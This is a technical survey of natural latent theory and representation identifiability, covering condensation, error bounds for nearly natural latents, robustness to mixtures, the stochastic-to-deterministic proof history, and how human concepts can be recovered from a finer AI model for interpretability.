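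2. **The top latent.** Let Y′₁₂₃ be the top latent of the second condensation. It is redundant over every pair of observables, so both (Y₁₂, Y₁₂₃) and (Y₁₃, Y₁₂₃) determine it. Given Y₁₂₃, the latents Y₁₂ and Y₁₃ are independent, so Y₁₂₃ alone determines Y′₁₂₃, by the same reasoning as in the proof of the main theorem. The argument also works in reverse.
3. **Single observables.** In either condensation, the latents that contribute to X1 determine it and are determined by it, so the two collections determine each other.

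Step 1 also applies when Bob's model is not a perfect condensation. If his latent mediates between pictures 1 and 2, it determines Alice's lamp and clock together.

The same step shows that perfection is a strict condition, since it requires every pair of observables to have an exact natural latent, and even then it is not guaranteed. In the earlier example of two coin tosses and a record of whether they differ, every pair is independent, so no latent that contributes to two or more observables can carry any information. The observables must then be stored separately, which takes 3 bits, although their joint entropy is only 2 bits.

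### Where the guarantees differ

Both approaches identify the lamp, and the lamp and clock as a block. Yao and colleagues' theorem also recovers the clock by itself, up to an invertible rescaling, if its reading is continuous and independent of the lamp. Condensation determines the clock only together with the lamp. In the version with fair bits, a bit that records whether the lamp and clock bits differ could replace the clock bit, and the condensation would still be perfect. The new bit is also independent of the lamp, so requiring independence in condensation would not exclude it.

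The approaches also treat unexplained dependence differently. If cameras 1 and 3 share a power supply that makes their exposures correlated, the learner can still recover the lamp from their pictures, as in the two-view case. But no perfect condensation exists, because those two pictures no longer have an exact natural latent.

Yao and colleagues' theorem applies to trainable encoders if the data come from a generator of the assumed kind. Condensation places few restrictions on the form of the latents and doesn't require a true generator, but Eisenstat's paper gives no algorithm for finding a good condensation. Both approaches require everyone to divide the data into the same observables. Demski notes that agents need only agree that these observables exist, and may disagree about their values.

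### When components match one to one

A single observable rarely reveals every latent behind it. *Research Directions in Condensation* (Eisenstat, 2026) therefore proposes "almost perfect" condensation, in which a latent only has to be nearly computable from any sufficiently large group of the observables it contributes to. In one example, the latents are the biases of several dice, and each observable is the sum from rolling two different dice. Many sums together reveal each die's bias, although a single sum reveals little about it.

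Eisenstat describes three levels of agreement, without giving full proofs. The latents of two almost perfect condensations match one to one if both are "well separated", which roughly means that any two latents contribute to clearly different sets of observables. If only one condensation is well separated, each of its latents corresponds to a group of latents in the other. If neither is, each latent is still nearly determined by a small number of latents in the other condensation.

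A random walk illustrates the weakest level. One model might split the walk's time span in half, record the position at the split and then do the same for each half. Another might split at different points. The recorded positions don't match one to one, but a few from one model give a good estimate of any coarse-scale position in the other. Visual scenes may have a similar problem. A tree and one of its branches are separate latents, but if the branch is a large part of the tree, they affect many of the same observables.

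Kirchner tested the conditioned score on features extracted from small language models by two methods. Sparse autoencoders describe a network's internal activity with many features that are mostly inactive, while principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions of greatest variation. Kirchner assigned each feature to the word positions it shared information with. On artificial data with seven planted concepts, the autoencoder achieved 86% of the best possible improvement in score. It also scored better than PCA on the openings of children's stories.

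PCA did better than the autoencoder when GPT-2 small had to recognise which of 50 words had been repeated. The autoencoder used separate yes-or-no features for individual words, so a few of them gave little information about which of the 50 had been repeated. These results show that the score can rank methods, but Kirchner did not test the theorem's prediction that two high-scoring sets of features agree.

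### Interventions on groups of latents

Interventions can separate latents that affect all the same observables, but only if they act on those latents separately. Von Kügelgen and colleagues study interventions that each target a single latent. They prove that, without more direct supervision, a learner can at best use interventional data to recover the latents up to reordering and element-wise rescaling.

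*On the Identifiability of Causal Abstractions* (Li, Kaba and Ravanbakhsh, 2025) studies interventions that may change several latents at once. The learner sees pairs of observations from before and after a random intervention, but doesn't know its targets. Earlier work had shown that such pairs identify the causal model if every latent can be the sole target of an intervention. Li and colleagues consider this condition unrealistic for many systems and allow interventions on arbitrary groups of latents. They use the set of possible interventions to calculate how finely the learner can identify the causal model. The result may be an abstraction, meaning a causal model that describes the system in less detail.

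Suppose daylight influences both a lamp and a heater, and every available intervention resets the two together. A model that replaces them with an invertible mixture can still fit every pair of observations, so the learner can't separate them. But a coarser model can represent the lamp and heater as one variable, with an arrow from daylight to it. An intervention on the lamp alone could justify dividing that variable, even if every camera records both devices.

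## What is left of uniqueness when the conditions hold only approximately?

In practice, the assumptions of the theorems hold only approximately. Because real cameras make mistakes, a latent satisfies mediation and redundancy only approximately. Alice's and Bob's predictions rarely match exactly, so they don't fully agree on the distribution of the observables. With limited data and imperfect training, a learner never quite reaches the model that the theorems describe. Some of these departures change the latents only slightly, but others can change them enormously.

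### A bound for nearly natural latents

Suppose that Λ nearly mediates between X1 and X2, and that Λ′ is nearly redundant over them. The mediation error is the dependence that Λ leaves unexplained, ε_med = I(X1;X2|Λ). The redundancy error, ε_red, is the larger of H(Λ′|X1) and H(Λ′|X2), the uncertainty about Λ′ that remains after seeing one observable. Wentworth and Lorell prove that

H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red.

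Their proof adds up the errors of a series of diagrams. *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* replaces the diagrams with standard inequalities, which can be applied as follows:

1. Split the uncertainty about Λ′ into a part that X1 removes and a part that it doesn't: H(Λ′|Λ) = I(Λ′;X1|Λ) + H(Λ′|X1,Λ). The last term is at most H(Λ′|X1).
2. Adding X2 to Λ′ can't reduce its information about X1, so I(Λ′;X1|Λ) is at most I(X1;X2|Λ) + I(Λ′;X1|X2,Λ). The last term is at most H(Λ′|X2).
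3. Together these give H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ I(X1;X2|Λ) + H(Λ′|X1) + H(Λ′|X2).

If two latents are both nearly natural, each therefore nearly determines the other.

Wentworth and Lorell illustrate the bound with a coin whose bias is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. Carol flips it 1,000 times, notes the median result (in effect, whether heads or tails came up more often), and then flips it 1,000 more times. The two batches are independent given the bias, so the bias mediates with no error. The medians of the two batches nearly always match, and knowing the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's median. The theorem then implies that knowing the bias leaves at most 2 × 0.058 ≈ 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that median.

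The first batch determines its own median exactly, so one of the two redundancy errors is zero and step 3 gives the tighter bound of 0.058 bits. The true value is about 0.04 bits, calculated directly using a normal approximation.

If h bits of uncertainty remain, the best guess is wrong at most h/2 of the time, so with 0.12 bits the error rate is at most 6%. This error rate is an average over all coins. For a coin that is almost fair, knowing the bias hardly helps to predict the median.

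The median is nearly redundant, but it isn't a natural latent. The two batches share about 3.9 bits of information, by the same kind of approximation, and the median leaves about 2.9 of them unexplained.

When there are more than two observables, Wentworth and Lorell's error bound grows with the number of observables, so they prefer to treat 1,000 rolls of a die as two batches of 500.

### One per cent noise

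Let X1 be a fair bit, and let X2 be a copy of X1 that is sometimes replaced with an independent fair coin toss.

| How often the device replaces X2 | Common part | Mutual information | H(X1\|X2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| 1% of the time | 0 | 0.955 bits | 0.045 bits |
| 10% of the time | 0 | 0.714 bits | 0.286 bits |

Even 1% noise makes all four combinations of the two bits possible. Their common part is then a constant, so no informative latent is exactly redundant.

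The approximate conditions are much less sensitive to noise. Noise of 1% eliminates the exact natural latent, but X1 is still a very good approximate one, because it mediates exactly and its redundancy error is only 0.045 bits.

### The trade-off between the two errors

With other kinds of noise, no latent comes close to satisfying both conditions. An identity that holds for every latent and every pair of observables helps explain why. It uses the stochastic redundancy errors, I(Λ;X2|X1) and I(Λ;X1|X2), which measure how much one observable reveals about Λ once the other is known. These are never larger than the deterministic errors, H(Λ|X1) and H(Λ|X2), so any lower bound on the stochastic errors also holds for the deterministic ones.

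1. The information that Λ carries about both observables is what it carries about X2, plus what X1 adds: I(Λ;X1,X2) = I(Λ;X2) + I(Λ;X1|X2).
2. The information that Λ and X1 together carry about X2 can be split in two ways: I(X1;X2) + I(Λ;X2|X1) = I(Λ;X2) + I(X1;X2|Λ).
3. Solving each equation for its redundancy error and adding the results cancels I(Λ;X2), which leaves

I(Λ;X2|X1) + I(Λ;X1|X2) = I(Λ;X1,X2) − I(X1;X2) + I(X1;X2|Λ).

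The total redundancy error equals the information Λ carries beyond the mutual information, plus the mediation error. If the mediation error is zero, the total is smallest for Wyner's simplest mediator.

For Gaussian observables with correlation r, this mediator carries ½ log₂((1 + r)/(1 − r)) bits, and the mutual information is −½ log₂(1 − r²). The difference is log₂(1 + r), so under exact mediation at least one view has a redundancy error of at least ½ log₂(1 + r). The two light sensors, with a correlation of 0.8, share 0.74 bits. A latent that explains all of their dependence must carry at least 1.58 bits, so the redundancy error is at least 0.42 bits for one of the sensors.

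A latent that leaves some dependence unexplained can do better on redundancy. Let ρ be the correlation that remains between the sensors once Λ is known, so that the mediation error is −½ log₂(1 − ρ²). The smallest redundancy error that both views can achieve is then

½ log₂((1 + r)/(1 + ρ)).

To reach this limit, write each reading as √a W + √(1 − a) Nᵢ, where W is the latent, the noises N1 and N2 have correlation ρ, and a = (r − ρ)/(1 − ρ). Sula and Gastpar's solution of a relaxed version of Wyner's problem shows that no other latent does better. For the light sensors, the limits are:

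| Mediation error | Smallest redundancy error for each sensor |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.42 bits |
| 0.05 bits | 0.26 bits |
| 0.16 bits | 0.16 bits |
| 0.74 bits | 0 |

The curve is steepest at the start, where leaving 7% of the shared information unexplained reduces the redundancy error by almost 40%. But no latent over these sensors has all its errors below about 0.16 bits.

Better sensors don't remove this limit. As the correlation approaches 1, the smallest achievable error rises to about 0.21 bits, though it becomes a smaller fraction of the information the sensors share, which is 2.8 bits at a correlation of 0.99. The error disappears only when the readings are identical, because either reading is then an exact natural latent.

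The coin's bias behaves similarly. Once Carol has one large batch of flips, a second batch of the same size halves the variance of her estimate, which reduces her uncertainty about the bias by half a bit (½ log₂ 2) however large the batches are. The exact bias therefore never becomes nearly redundant. Rounding it reduces the redundancy error, but the two batches then share information about where the bias lies within the rounding interval, which increases the mediation error.

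The noisy bit differs from the light sensors because its values are well separated. If observers rarely mistake one value for another, a latent can be almost exactly natural. A continuous quantity that each observer measures with independent noise lacks this separation.

### How identifiability theorems treat noise

Many identifiability theorems assume no noise. The content theorem for two views, for example, needs encoders whose outputs match exactly. If independent noise makes every pair of views possible, only constant encoders can match on all of them, so the proof no longer applies.

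Other theorems, such as those for the identifiable variational autoencoder and the three sensors, include noise in the model, so the latent can be identifiable even though its value in a single case remains uncertain. In natural latent theory, that uncertainty counts as an error in the conditions.

### When two agents' predictions are only close

The bound on nearly natural latents still assumes that Alice's and Bob's models give the observables the same distribution. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* shows by counterexample that if the distributions are only close in KL divergence, Alice's and Bob's natural latents may not carry nearly the same information.

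A channel takes in a million random bits, X1, and puts out a million bits, X2. It either works perfectly, so that X2 = X1, or is broken, so that X2 is random and independent of X1. Alice assigns probability 2⁻⁵⁰ to the channel being broken, and Bob assigns probability 2⁻⁵⁰ to it working.

- **The distance between their predictions** is about 50 bits of KL divergence in either direction, because it takes about 50 bits of evidence to overturn odds of 2⁵⁰ to 1.
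- **Alice's natural latent** is X1. It mediates exactly, and its redundancy error is about 2⁻⁵⁰ × 1,000,000, or less than a billionth of a bit.
- **Bob's natural latent** is a constant. It is exactly redundant, and its mediation error is also less than a billionth of a bit.

Each latent is almost perfectly natural under its owner's model, but one contains a million bits and the other contains none. A longer message widens the gap without increasing the KL divergence.

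A divergence of fifty bits is large enough that a single use of the channel would almost certainly show who was right. A small change to the example, not in the post, makes the divergence tiny. Suppose both agents expect the channel to be idle 99.99% of the time, with both ends showing an "idle" signal. They disagree only about the remaining 0.01%, so the KL divergence falls to 0.005 bits. Bob's natural latent now records whether the channel is idle. Alice's also contains the message, so it still holds an average of 100 bits that Bob's lacks.

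The post considers three ways to repair the theory:

- **Measure closeness differently.** The two distributions seem intuitively far apart, so KL divergence may be the wrong measure. But the theory is meant to connect with information theory and thermodynamics, which use KL divergence.
- **Choose a more robust latent.** Each agent can build a latent by drawing a new value for every observable from its distribution given the others. In the channel example, the two resulting latents still differ by about a million bits. But the agents nearly agree on what each value of the latent implies about the observables, to within about 100 bits on average. A later addition to the post proves a general bound of this kind, which gets worse in proportion to the number of observables.
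- **Use one distribution.** Both agents could look for latents that are natural under the true distribution of the environment, as far as they can estimate it.

Some readers questioned whether the theory needs repair. A short scientific paper can overturn a researcher's view of how the brain works, so a little evidence sometimes should change which concepts a person uses. On this view, Alice and Bob have different latents because they have different beliefs about the world. That would make the result reasonable, but it wouldn't help them translate between their latents.

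### Networks with similar outputs

Trained neural networks have a similar problem. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity*, study models that assign probabilities to labels y for an input x:

p(y | x) ∝ exp(f(x) · g(y)).

The vector f(x) is the network's representation of the input, and g(y) is a vector for the label. In a language model, x is the text so far and y is the next word or word fragment. Image classifiers have the same form.

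If two such models give exactly the same probabilities, their representations are linearly related. To see why, choose a reference label y₀. For either model,

log p(y | x) − log p(y₀ | x) = f(x) · (g(y) − g(y₀)).

The left side is the same for both models. If the representations have M dimensions, M suitable labels give enough linear equations to express one model's representation in terms of the other's, f(x) = A f′(x). This requires a diversity condition, which is that the representations do not all lie in a smaller subspace and neither do the label vectors. The condition is easy to satisfy in a model such as GPT-2, which has about 50,000 word fragments and far fewer dimensions. Roeder, Metz and Kingma proved this linear guarantee in 2020.

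Nielsen and colleagues show that this guarantee fails when the probabilities are only close in KL divergence. For example, one model's label vectors could be points on a circle, with each input's representation near the vector for its correct label. A second model could put the same labels on the circle in a different order and move the inputs with them. If the label vectors are long, both models give nearly all the probability to the same label for each input, so the KL divergence is tiny, but no linear map turns one arrangement into the other.

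They calculated several measures for one such pair of models. A mean canonical correlation of 1 would mean that the representations are linearly related.

| Length of label vectors | KL divergence | Mean canonical correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

If each input has only one correct label, two classifiers can therefore both come arbitrarily close to a perfect training loss while having very different representations.

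The researchers found a similar pattern in networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, using two-dimensional representations that they could plot. The trucks lay between the cars and the ships in one network, but between the cars and the horses in another. The two networks had almost equal test losses, at 1.19 and 1.18, but the mean canonical correlation between their representations was only 0.55. However, the KL divergence between the networks was about 1.1, so their outputs were not nearly identical. The result is therefore evidence only that equally accurate networks can have different representations.

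As in the channel example, KL divergence gives too little weight to rare outcomes. Two models can both assign nearly all the probability to "truck" for a picture, while one ranks "ship" second and the other ranks "horse" second. This difference barely affects the KL divergence, but it determines how the representation is arranged.

Nielsen and colleagues therefore propose another measure, the log-likelihood variance distance. It compares the logarithms of the probabilities, so unlikely labels count as much as likely ones. It rescales each label's log probabilities by how much they vary, then measures how much the gap between the two models changes from input to input. It also makes a similar comparison across labels and takes the largest result. If this distance is at most ε, then the dissimilarity between the representations, where 0 is best, is at most 2Mε.

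In the constructed example, this distance correctly reflected the difference, staying at about 1.32 while the KL divergence fell almost to zero. But a dissimilarity of 1 means no relation, so the bound is informative only if ε is below 1/(2M), which is 0.0005 for a representation with 1,000 dimensions. Even the two-dimensional CIFAR-10 networks were too far apart for the bound to be informative.

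In experiments on synthetic data, wider networks had smaller distances and more similar representations. The representations of larger models may therefore be more similar than the theory can guarantee.

### Nearly identifiable representations

The linear guarantee covers only a network's last layer, which affects the output through a simple formula. The outputs of earlier layers pass through further nonlinear layers, which can compensate for a change in the representation. Nelson and colleagues ask how much this allows the earlier representations to vary.

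They call a representation ε-nearly identifiable up to a set H if any two ideally trained models, f and f′, satisfy

‖f − h ∘ f′‖ ≤ ε for some h in H.

The norm is the largest difference over all inputs, apart from a set of probability zero. Setting ε to zero recovers the usual definition.

Their main theorem divides the network into an encoder, which computes the representation, and a decoder, which computes the output from it. It assumes that training fixes the output uniquely. If the decoder stretches or shrinks small distances by a factor of at most 1 + L, the representation is nearly identifiable up to rotations, reflections and shifts, with

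ε = c √(2L + L²) Δ,

where c and Δ don't depend on the model. When L = 0, the decoder is a local isometry and the error vanishes. But the error rises quickly with even slight distortion. The square root is already 0.14 for a distortion of 1% and 0.46 for a distortion of 10%.

Linear ICA can then remove most of the remaining rotation, leaving only the order and signs of the coordinates unknown. If the error is ε before this step, it is at most Kε + K′ε² afterwards, where the constants K and K′ depend on the representation and the ICA method.

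These results describe stability between models. To recover the true latents, Nelson and colleagues also assume that the latents are independent and non-Gaussian, that the process generating the data distorts distances only slightly, and that the model reconstructs the data perfectly. For example, a white square moving sideways across a black picture meets the distance condition because each small step changes the same number of pixels, wherever the square is.

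In a test on handwritten digits, pairs of autoencoders agreed more closely when the decoder had less freedom to distort distances, as the theorem predicts.

They also compared separately trained copies of larger models. In one pair of masked autoencoders, which learn to fill in hidden parts of a picture, the average mismatch after the best reordering of coordinates was 0.197 of the latent space's diameter. ICA reduced this to 0.145, and the best rotation reduced it to 0.109. ICA therefore achieved 59% of the best rotation's improvement without comparing the two models. For the language model Pythia-160M, it achieved only 25%.

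Nelson and colleagues applied ICA to a model of microscope pictures of cells to separate biological effects from differences between laboratory batches. For all six genes they tested, this made it easier to tell in new batches whether a gene had been disrupted. The result shows that the coordinates are useful, but the true latents are unknown.

The theory allows for error but still assumes unlimited data and perfect training. The error ε comes from the decoder's flexibility, so more data would not reduce it.

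### How much data is enough

Lyu and Fu gave the first results on nonlinear ICA with limited data in 2022. Jiang (2026), in *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, derives a faster rate for generalized contrastive learning, which uses an auxiliary variable. The number of samples required is proportional to

(d + log(1/δ)) / (ε²Δ).

Here d is the number of latents and Δ measures how strongly the auxiliary variable changes their distribution. With this many samples, the average correlation between the learned and true latents is at least 1 − ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Jiang also proves a matching lower bound, so no method can improve on this rate without further assumptions.

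Halving the error thus requires four times as much data, and keeping the same error with an auxiliary variable half as informative requires twice as much. The formula leaves out constants that depend on the problem, so a researcher can't use it to decide whether to collect a thousand observations or a million.

The result also assumes that the learner finds the best network for the available data. Jiang extends it to ordinary gradient-based training, but only under a condition that rules out getting stuck at a poor solution. In simulations, the predictions about the number of latents and the auxiliary variable held almost perfectly, but the prediction that the error would fall in proportion to n^(−0.5) for n samples did not hold. After trying many configurations, Jiang obtained a falling error with a larger network, but the exponent was only −0.0014. At that rate, a hundred times as much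 data would reduce the error by about 0.6%, instead of the predicted 90%.

Jiang attributes the gap to optimisation and reports that the theory holds under more favourable training conditions. In these experiments, at least, the shortage of data did not limit the accuracy.

Natural latents raise a different statistical problem. An exact redundant latent requires some combinations of observables to be impossible, but we can't distinguish an impossible combination from a rare one using a finite sample. Suppose two sensors agree about a lamp in all of 1,000 trials. At the 95% confidence level, they might still disagree up to 0.3% of the time. For a single bit, this allows a redundancy error of at most about 0.03 bits. For the million-bit channel, the same failure rate would allow an error of about 3,000 bits. The amount of data needed to establish approximate redundancy therefore depends on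 how much information the latent could contain.

### From stochastic to deterministic natural latents

The bound at the start of this section applies to latents an observer can nearly compute. Stochastic natural latents may also contain randomness of their own. They are easier to look for in data, because a researcher only has to find three variables, each of which mediates between the other two. In the exact case, a deterministic natural latent exists whenever a stochastic one does. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that this also holds approximately, with errors larger by at most a constant factor, and in April 2025 they offered $500 for a proof.

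Three deterministic candidates are always available. A constant has no redundancy error and a mediation error of I(X1;X2). A copy of X1 mediates exactly and has a redundancy error of H(X1|X2), and a copy of X2 mediates exactly and has a redundancy error of H(X2|X1). *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* uses these candidates to put an upper bound on the smallest error for any distribution. The conjecture is therefore interesting only when a stochastic latent has much smaller errors than all three.

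Wentworth and Lorell published a proof in August 2025, in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, with a factor of nine. It had two main steps:

1. **Resample the latent.** Draw a new latent from the distribution of Λ given X2 alone. Once X2 is known, X1 can't reveal anything more about it, so one redundancy condition holds exactly. A separate lemma was meant to show that the other errors stay small.
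2. **Merge its values.** Among latents that satisfy this condition exactly, choose one whose errors can't all be improved further. Merging the values that can occur with the same observation then gives a function of X2.

The lemma came from *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*. In October 2025, Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found a mistake in it. The proof replaced the latent with a constant most of the time, which made all the errors as small as desired. It then used an approximation to KL divergence that works when two distributions are almost equal.

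But that approximation holds only when the ratio of the two probabilities is close to 1, and the replacement doesn't change the ratio. If probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1 become 0.0002 and 0.0001, one is still twice the other. Gillen and Harwood first found a case where resampling increased the error more than tenfold, and then a family of cases where the increase had no limit. The lemma was therefore false for every constant factor, so the proof of the main theorem also failed.

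The conjecture itself could still be true. When Gillen and Harwood searched for counterexamples, the best deterministic latent's error was always within a factor of two of the stochastic latent's error.

At the end of October, Lorell proved a version of the lemma with a different measure of error, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the average KL divergence of two distributions from their midpoint. In this version, each error after resampling is at most five times the sum of the original errors. This repaired the lemma but not the theorem, and Lorell was unsure whether the new measure was the right one. One reason for doubt is that it never exceeds 1 bit, so it can't measure how much information a million-bit latent has lost.

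Lorell (2026), in *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic*, finally proved the conjecture in August 2026, after about a month of work with language models. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. It uses the original measures of error and applies to any two observables with finitely many values. For some constant C, there is always a deterministic function Γ of the observables such that, for every latent Λ,

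I(X1;X2|Γ) + H(Γ|X1) + H(Γ|X2) ≤ C × [I(X1;X2|Λ) + I(Λ;X2|X1) + I(Λ;X1|X2)].

Lorell's proof gave C = 1771. Another researcher, who had independently written the conjecture in Lean, confirmed that the proof also established that version. By late August 2026, further Lean proofs had reduced C to 96, shown that it can't be lower than 1.948, and extended the result to any number of observables, with a bound that depends on their number.

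The theorem limits the sum of the errors. A stronger version, in which Γ must leave no more dependence unexplained than Λ does, is false. For example, let X1 be a fair bit and X2 a copy that is wrong 10% of the time. Let Λ reveal X1 in a random 1% of cases and otherwise be blank. Λ explains slightly more of the dependence between X1 and X2 than a constant would, so the stronger version rules out a constant Γ. Every other Γ has a total redundancy error of at least 0.47 bits, 100 times that of Λ. This ratio grows without limit as Λ reveals X1 less often.

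The theorem extends approximate uniqueness to stochastic latents. If Alice has a stochastic natural latent with total error s, there is a deterministic Γ that Bob's latent determines to within his own mediation error plus 96s. Γ may omit some of the information in Alice's latent, such as any private randomness it contains.

With a constant of 96, the guarantee is useful only when s is very small. For two binary observables, a constant latent already has a total error of at most 1 bit, so the guarantee adds nothing unless s is below about 0.01 bits. If the true constant is close to 2, as the numerical searches suggest, the guarantee would be informative for errors almost fifty times larger.

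## When can a human concept be recovered from a finer model?

Suppose a person describes the two-camera room by saying whether the lamp is off, dim or bright. Call this latent H. An AI system trained on the same pictures has a finer model, whose latent A also tracks each camera's exposure and the dust on each lens. The person wants to find H within the finer model, perhaps to ask the system about the lamp or give it a goal that mentions it. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* describes this kind of mapping, from a network's internals to the things people have concepts of, as the harder and more valuable part of interpretability research.

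"Recovering" H can mean three different things:

- **Existence.** H is a function of A.
- **Uniqueness.** H is the only latent, up to relabelling, that meets some stated conditions.
- **Procedure.** Someone can find the function from A to H with the data and computing power they have.

### What the natural latent theorem provides

Wentworth and Lorell's main theorem implies that a function from A to H exists if H is redundant over the two pictures and A mediates between them. Neither has to satisfy both conditions. In the room, each picture shows the lamp's setting and the finer model accounts for everything the pictures have in common, so the value of A determines the setting.

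The theorem matters most when A leaves out some of the information in the pictures. In a model without noise, X = f(A), the latent A determines the pictures completely, so every concept that a person can read off the pictures is a function of A, whether or not the concept is redundant. Every such concept is also a function of the raw pixels, so showing only that a function exists can be a weak result.

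H must also mediate to be unique, because redundancy alone would also allow coarser latents, such as whether the lamp is off. With all three settings, H meets both conditions, so every other natural latent over the same pictures is a relabelling of it. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* applies this to a network trained to predict the rolls of a biased die. Any directions in the network's activity that mediate between two batches of rolls must approximately encode the bias. If either batch alone also gives a good estimate of the activity along these directions, the directions carry approximately the same information as the bias.

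Neither result gives a procedure for recovering the concept. The translation rule in the existence proof uses f1, the function that computes H from the first picture. But f1 is the person's judgement about pictures, which the learner doesn't have. When H is natural and the pictures have only a few possible values, a learner can find the right grouping without help, from the connected components of the joint table. For real pictures, that table is far too large, and a little noise joins the components together. The groups are also unlabelled, so the learner can't tell which one corresponds to the setting the person calls "dim".

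### What labels, contrasts and interventions add

A simple example, not from these sources, shows how few labels a learner may need. Suppose A has 1,200 values, made up of three lamp settings and 20 exposures for each camera. If H could be any function of A, the learner would need a label for every value. If the learner has already found the three components and knows that H is redundant, one labelled example from each component is enough, because a redundant latent has a single value throughout a component. The three labels also show whether the person treats "dim" and "bright" as different.

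Labels can't separate concepts that always occur together. If every red bead in a collection is round and every blue one is square, the label "red" fits colour and shape equally well, however many beads someone labels. Labelling one blue round bead can show whether the label means colour or shape. An intervention creates this kind of contrast deliberately. For example, someone can repaint a bead without changing its shape and see which of the model's latents changes.

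The number of labels needed also depends on how the machine's latents relate to the person's concepts. Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, consider ℓ yes-or-no concepts that can change independently. If the machine's latents mix these concepts in an invertible way, matching the two could take up to 2^ℓ labelled examples, or 1,024 for ten concepts. If each concept has its own latent, about ℓ examples are enough, because intervening once on each concept shows which latent matches it.

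Component-wise identifiability can therefore greatly reduce the number of labels needed to recover concepts. In *Sample-efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees* (2025), a causal representation learning method first recovers the causal variables up to order and element-wise rescaling. Labels are then needed only to match variables to concepts and to fit one regression per concept.

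### Transferring names

Marconato and colleagues describe interpretability as a game of transferring names. Imagine that the person has one knob for each of their concepts and can see the machine's latents. The person turns the "colour" knob, looks for the latent that changes, and calls it "colour" too. Two conditions make this possible, and together they define alignment between the two sets of concepts:

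- Each machine latent depends on only one human concept, and stays the same when the others change.
- As that concept increases, the latent either rises on average throughout or falls on average throughout.

The first condition is equivalent to disentanglement. The second excludes latents that contain the right information in a shuffled order. If a latent encoded temperature but arranged the degrees at random, a person heating the object couldn't predict how the latent would change.

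For continuous latents without noise, component-wise identifiability implies both conditions if the person's concepts are the true latents, because a continuous invertible function of one number is either always increasing or always decreasing. The uniqueness of a natural latent doesn't guarantee either condition when the latent contains several concepts, because relabelling the latent can mix them together.

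Marconato and colleagues also allow concepts to match in blocks. For example, a machine might use polar coordinates for an object's position where a person thinks in terms of left and right. They require that the person can anticipate how the block changes. A block that mixed nose shape with sky colour would probably fail. Only user studies can settle such cases, so part of the definition depends on psychology.

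When concepts cause one another, the machine's causal model must also capture the relations between them. Heating metal changes its colour, so a person expects a change in the temperature latent to change the colour latent. If the model has no arrow between the two, intervening on the temperature latent gives the wrong result, even though each latent matches its concept.

Training on labels doesn't guarantee alignment either. Suppose a network learns the shape and size of a small figure from labelled pictures where the figure is always centred. When the figure later moves towards a corner, the latents for shape and size can reveal its position, although they should contain no information about it. Researchers call this concept leakage. Marconato and colleagues prove that aligned latents don't leak.

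### Recovering only a few concepts

A person who cares about five concepts may not need the other latents of a detailed model, so Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, ask when data determine only the chosen concepts. The mixing function f can be any injective, differentiable function, and Z doesn't have to be the process that actually produced the data. A basic concept is a direction a in the latent space, and its value for a picture is the weighted sum t = ⟨a, Z⟩. They assume concepts are linear because experiments show that trained networks often represent concepts, such as the sentiment of a sentence, in this way.

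The learner has one ordinary data set and several filtered ones. Each filter favours pictures in which one or more concepts have values near some target. For a single concept with target b, the filter keeps a picture with a probability proportional to a Gaussian function of t − b, with standard deviation σ. Comparing the filtered data with the ordinary data gives

log p(x | filtered) − log p(x) = −(t − b)²/(2σ²) + constant.

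Everything else about the picture cancels, as it does in the proofs for auxiliary variables. But one filter reveals only how far t is from b, and not on which side. A second filter with a different target removes this ambiguity:

log p(x | filter 1) − log p(x | filter 2) = t(b₁ − b₂)/σ² + constant.

The learner can now recover t, up to a shift and a scale. For n concepts, the theorem requires at least n + 1 filtered data sets plus the unfiltered one. The concept directions must be linearly independent, the targets must vary enough, and for every pair of concepts some filter must select on the first without selecting on the second. The learner then recovers the value of every concept up to order, shift and scale, without knowing which concepts each filter used. For five concepts in a latent space of 1,000 dimensions, seven data sets are typically enough. Rajendran and colleagues put the usual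 requirement for recovering all the latents at about 1,000 data sets.

Part of this reduction comes from human knowledge. Whoever filtered the pictures could already recognise the concepts, so their choice of pictures in effect labelled the data.

In simulations with two to four concepts and up to eight latents, the recovered values had average correlations of 0.86 to 0.98 with the true ones. Rajendran and colleagues also steered LLaMA, a language model with 7 billion parameters, towards truthful answers. Its accuracy on a multiple-choice test rose from 25.7% to 29.5%, compared with 28.8% for the best existing method they tried. They assumed that the model already represented truth as a direction, so this experiment doesn't test the theorem.

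### Comparing classes

Ordinary classes, such as kinds of animal, usually differ in several concepts at once. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (Zheng, Xie and Zhang, 2025) shows how comparing classes can still separate these concepts. In its example, the class "shark" has the concepts *predator*, *sleek body* and *ocean*, while "turtle" has *ocean* and *shell*. The result assumes that the concepts that vary with class are independent given the class, and that f is smooth and invertible. The learner chooses a model with as few links between classes and concepts as possible.

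If the classes' effects on the concepts also vary enough, comparing two classes separates the concepts unique to each. For example, the learner can separate *predator* and *sleek body* from *ocean* and *shell*, but may not be able to separate *predator* from *sleek body*.

Separating every concept requires a condition called structural diversity. For each concept, there must be a class that has it and a group of classes that lack it but together have all the other concepts. To isolate *predator*, a researcher could add a harmless fish with a sleek body. The fish and the turtle together have *sleek body*, *ocean* and *shell*, and neither is a predator. When every concept meets the condition, the learner recovers them all up to order and element-wise rescaling. Concepts that don't vary with the class, such as lighting, form a separate block.

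This theorem doesn't require 2n + 1 classes, as the general auxiliary-variable theorem would. The pairwise result still helps when only some concepts differ between classes. But comparing dog breeds can't separate *barks* from *furry* if every breed has both.

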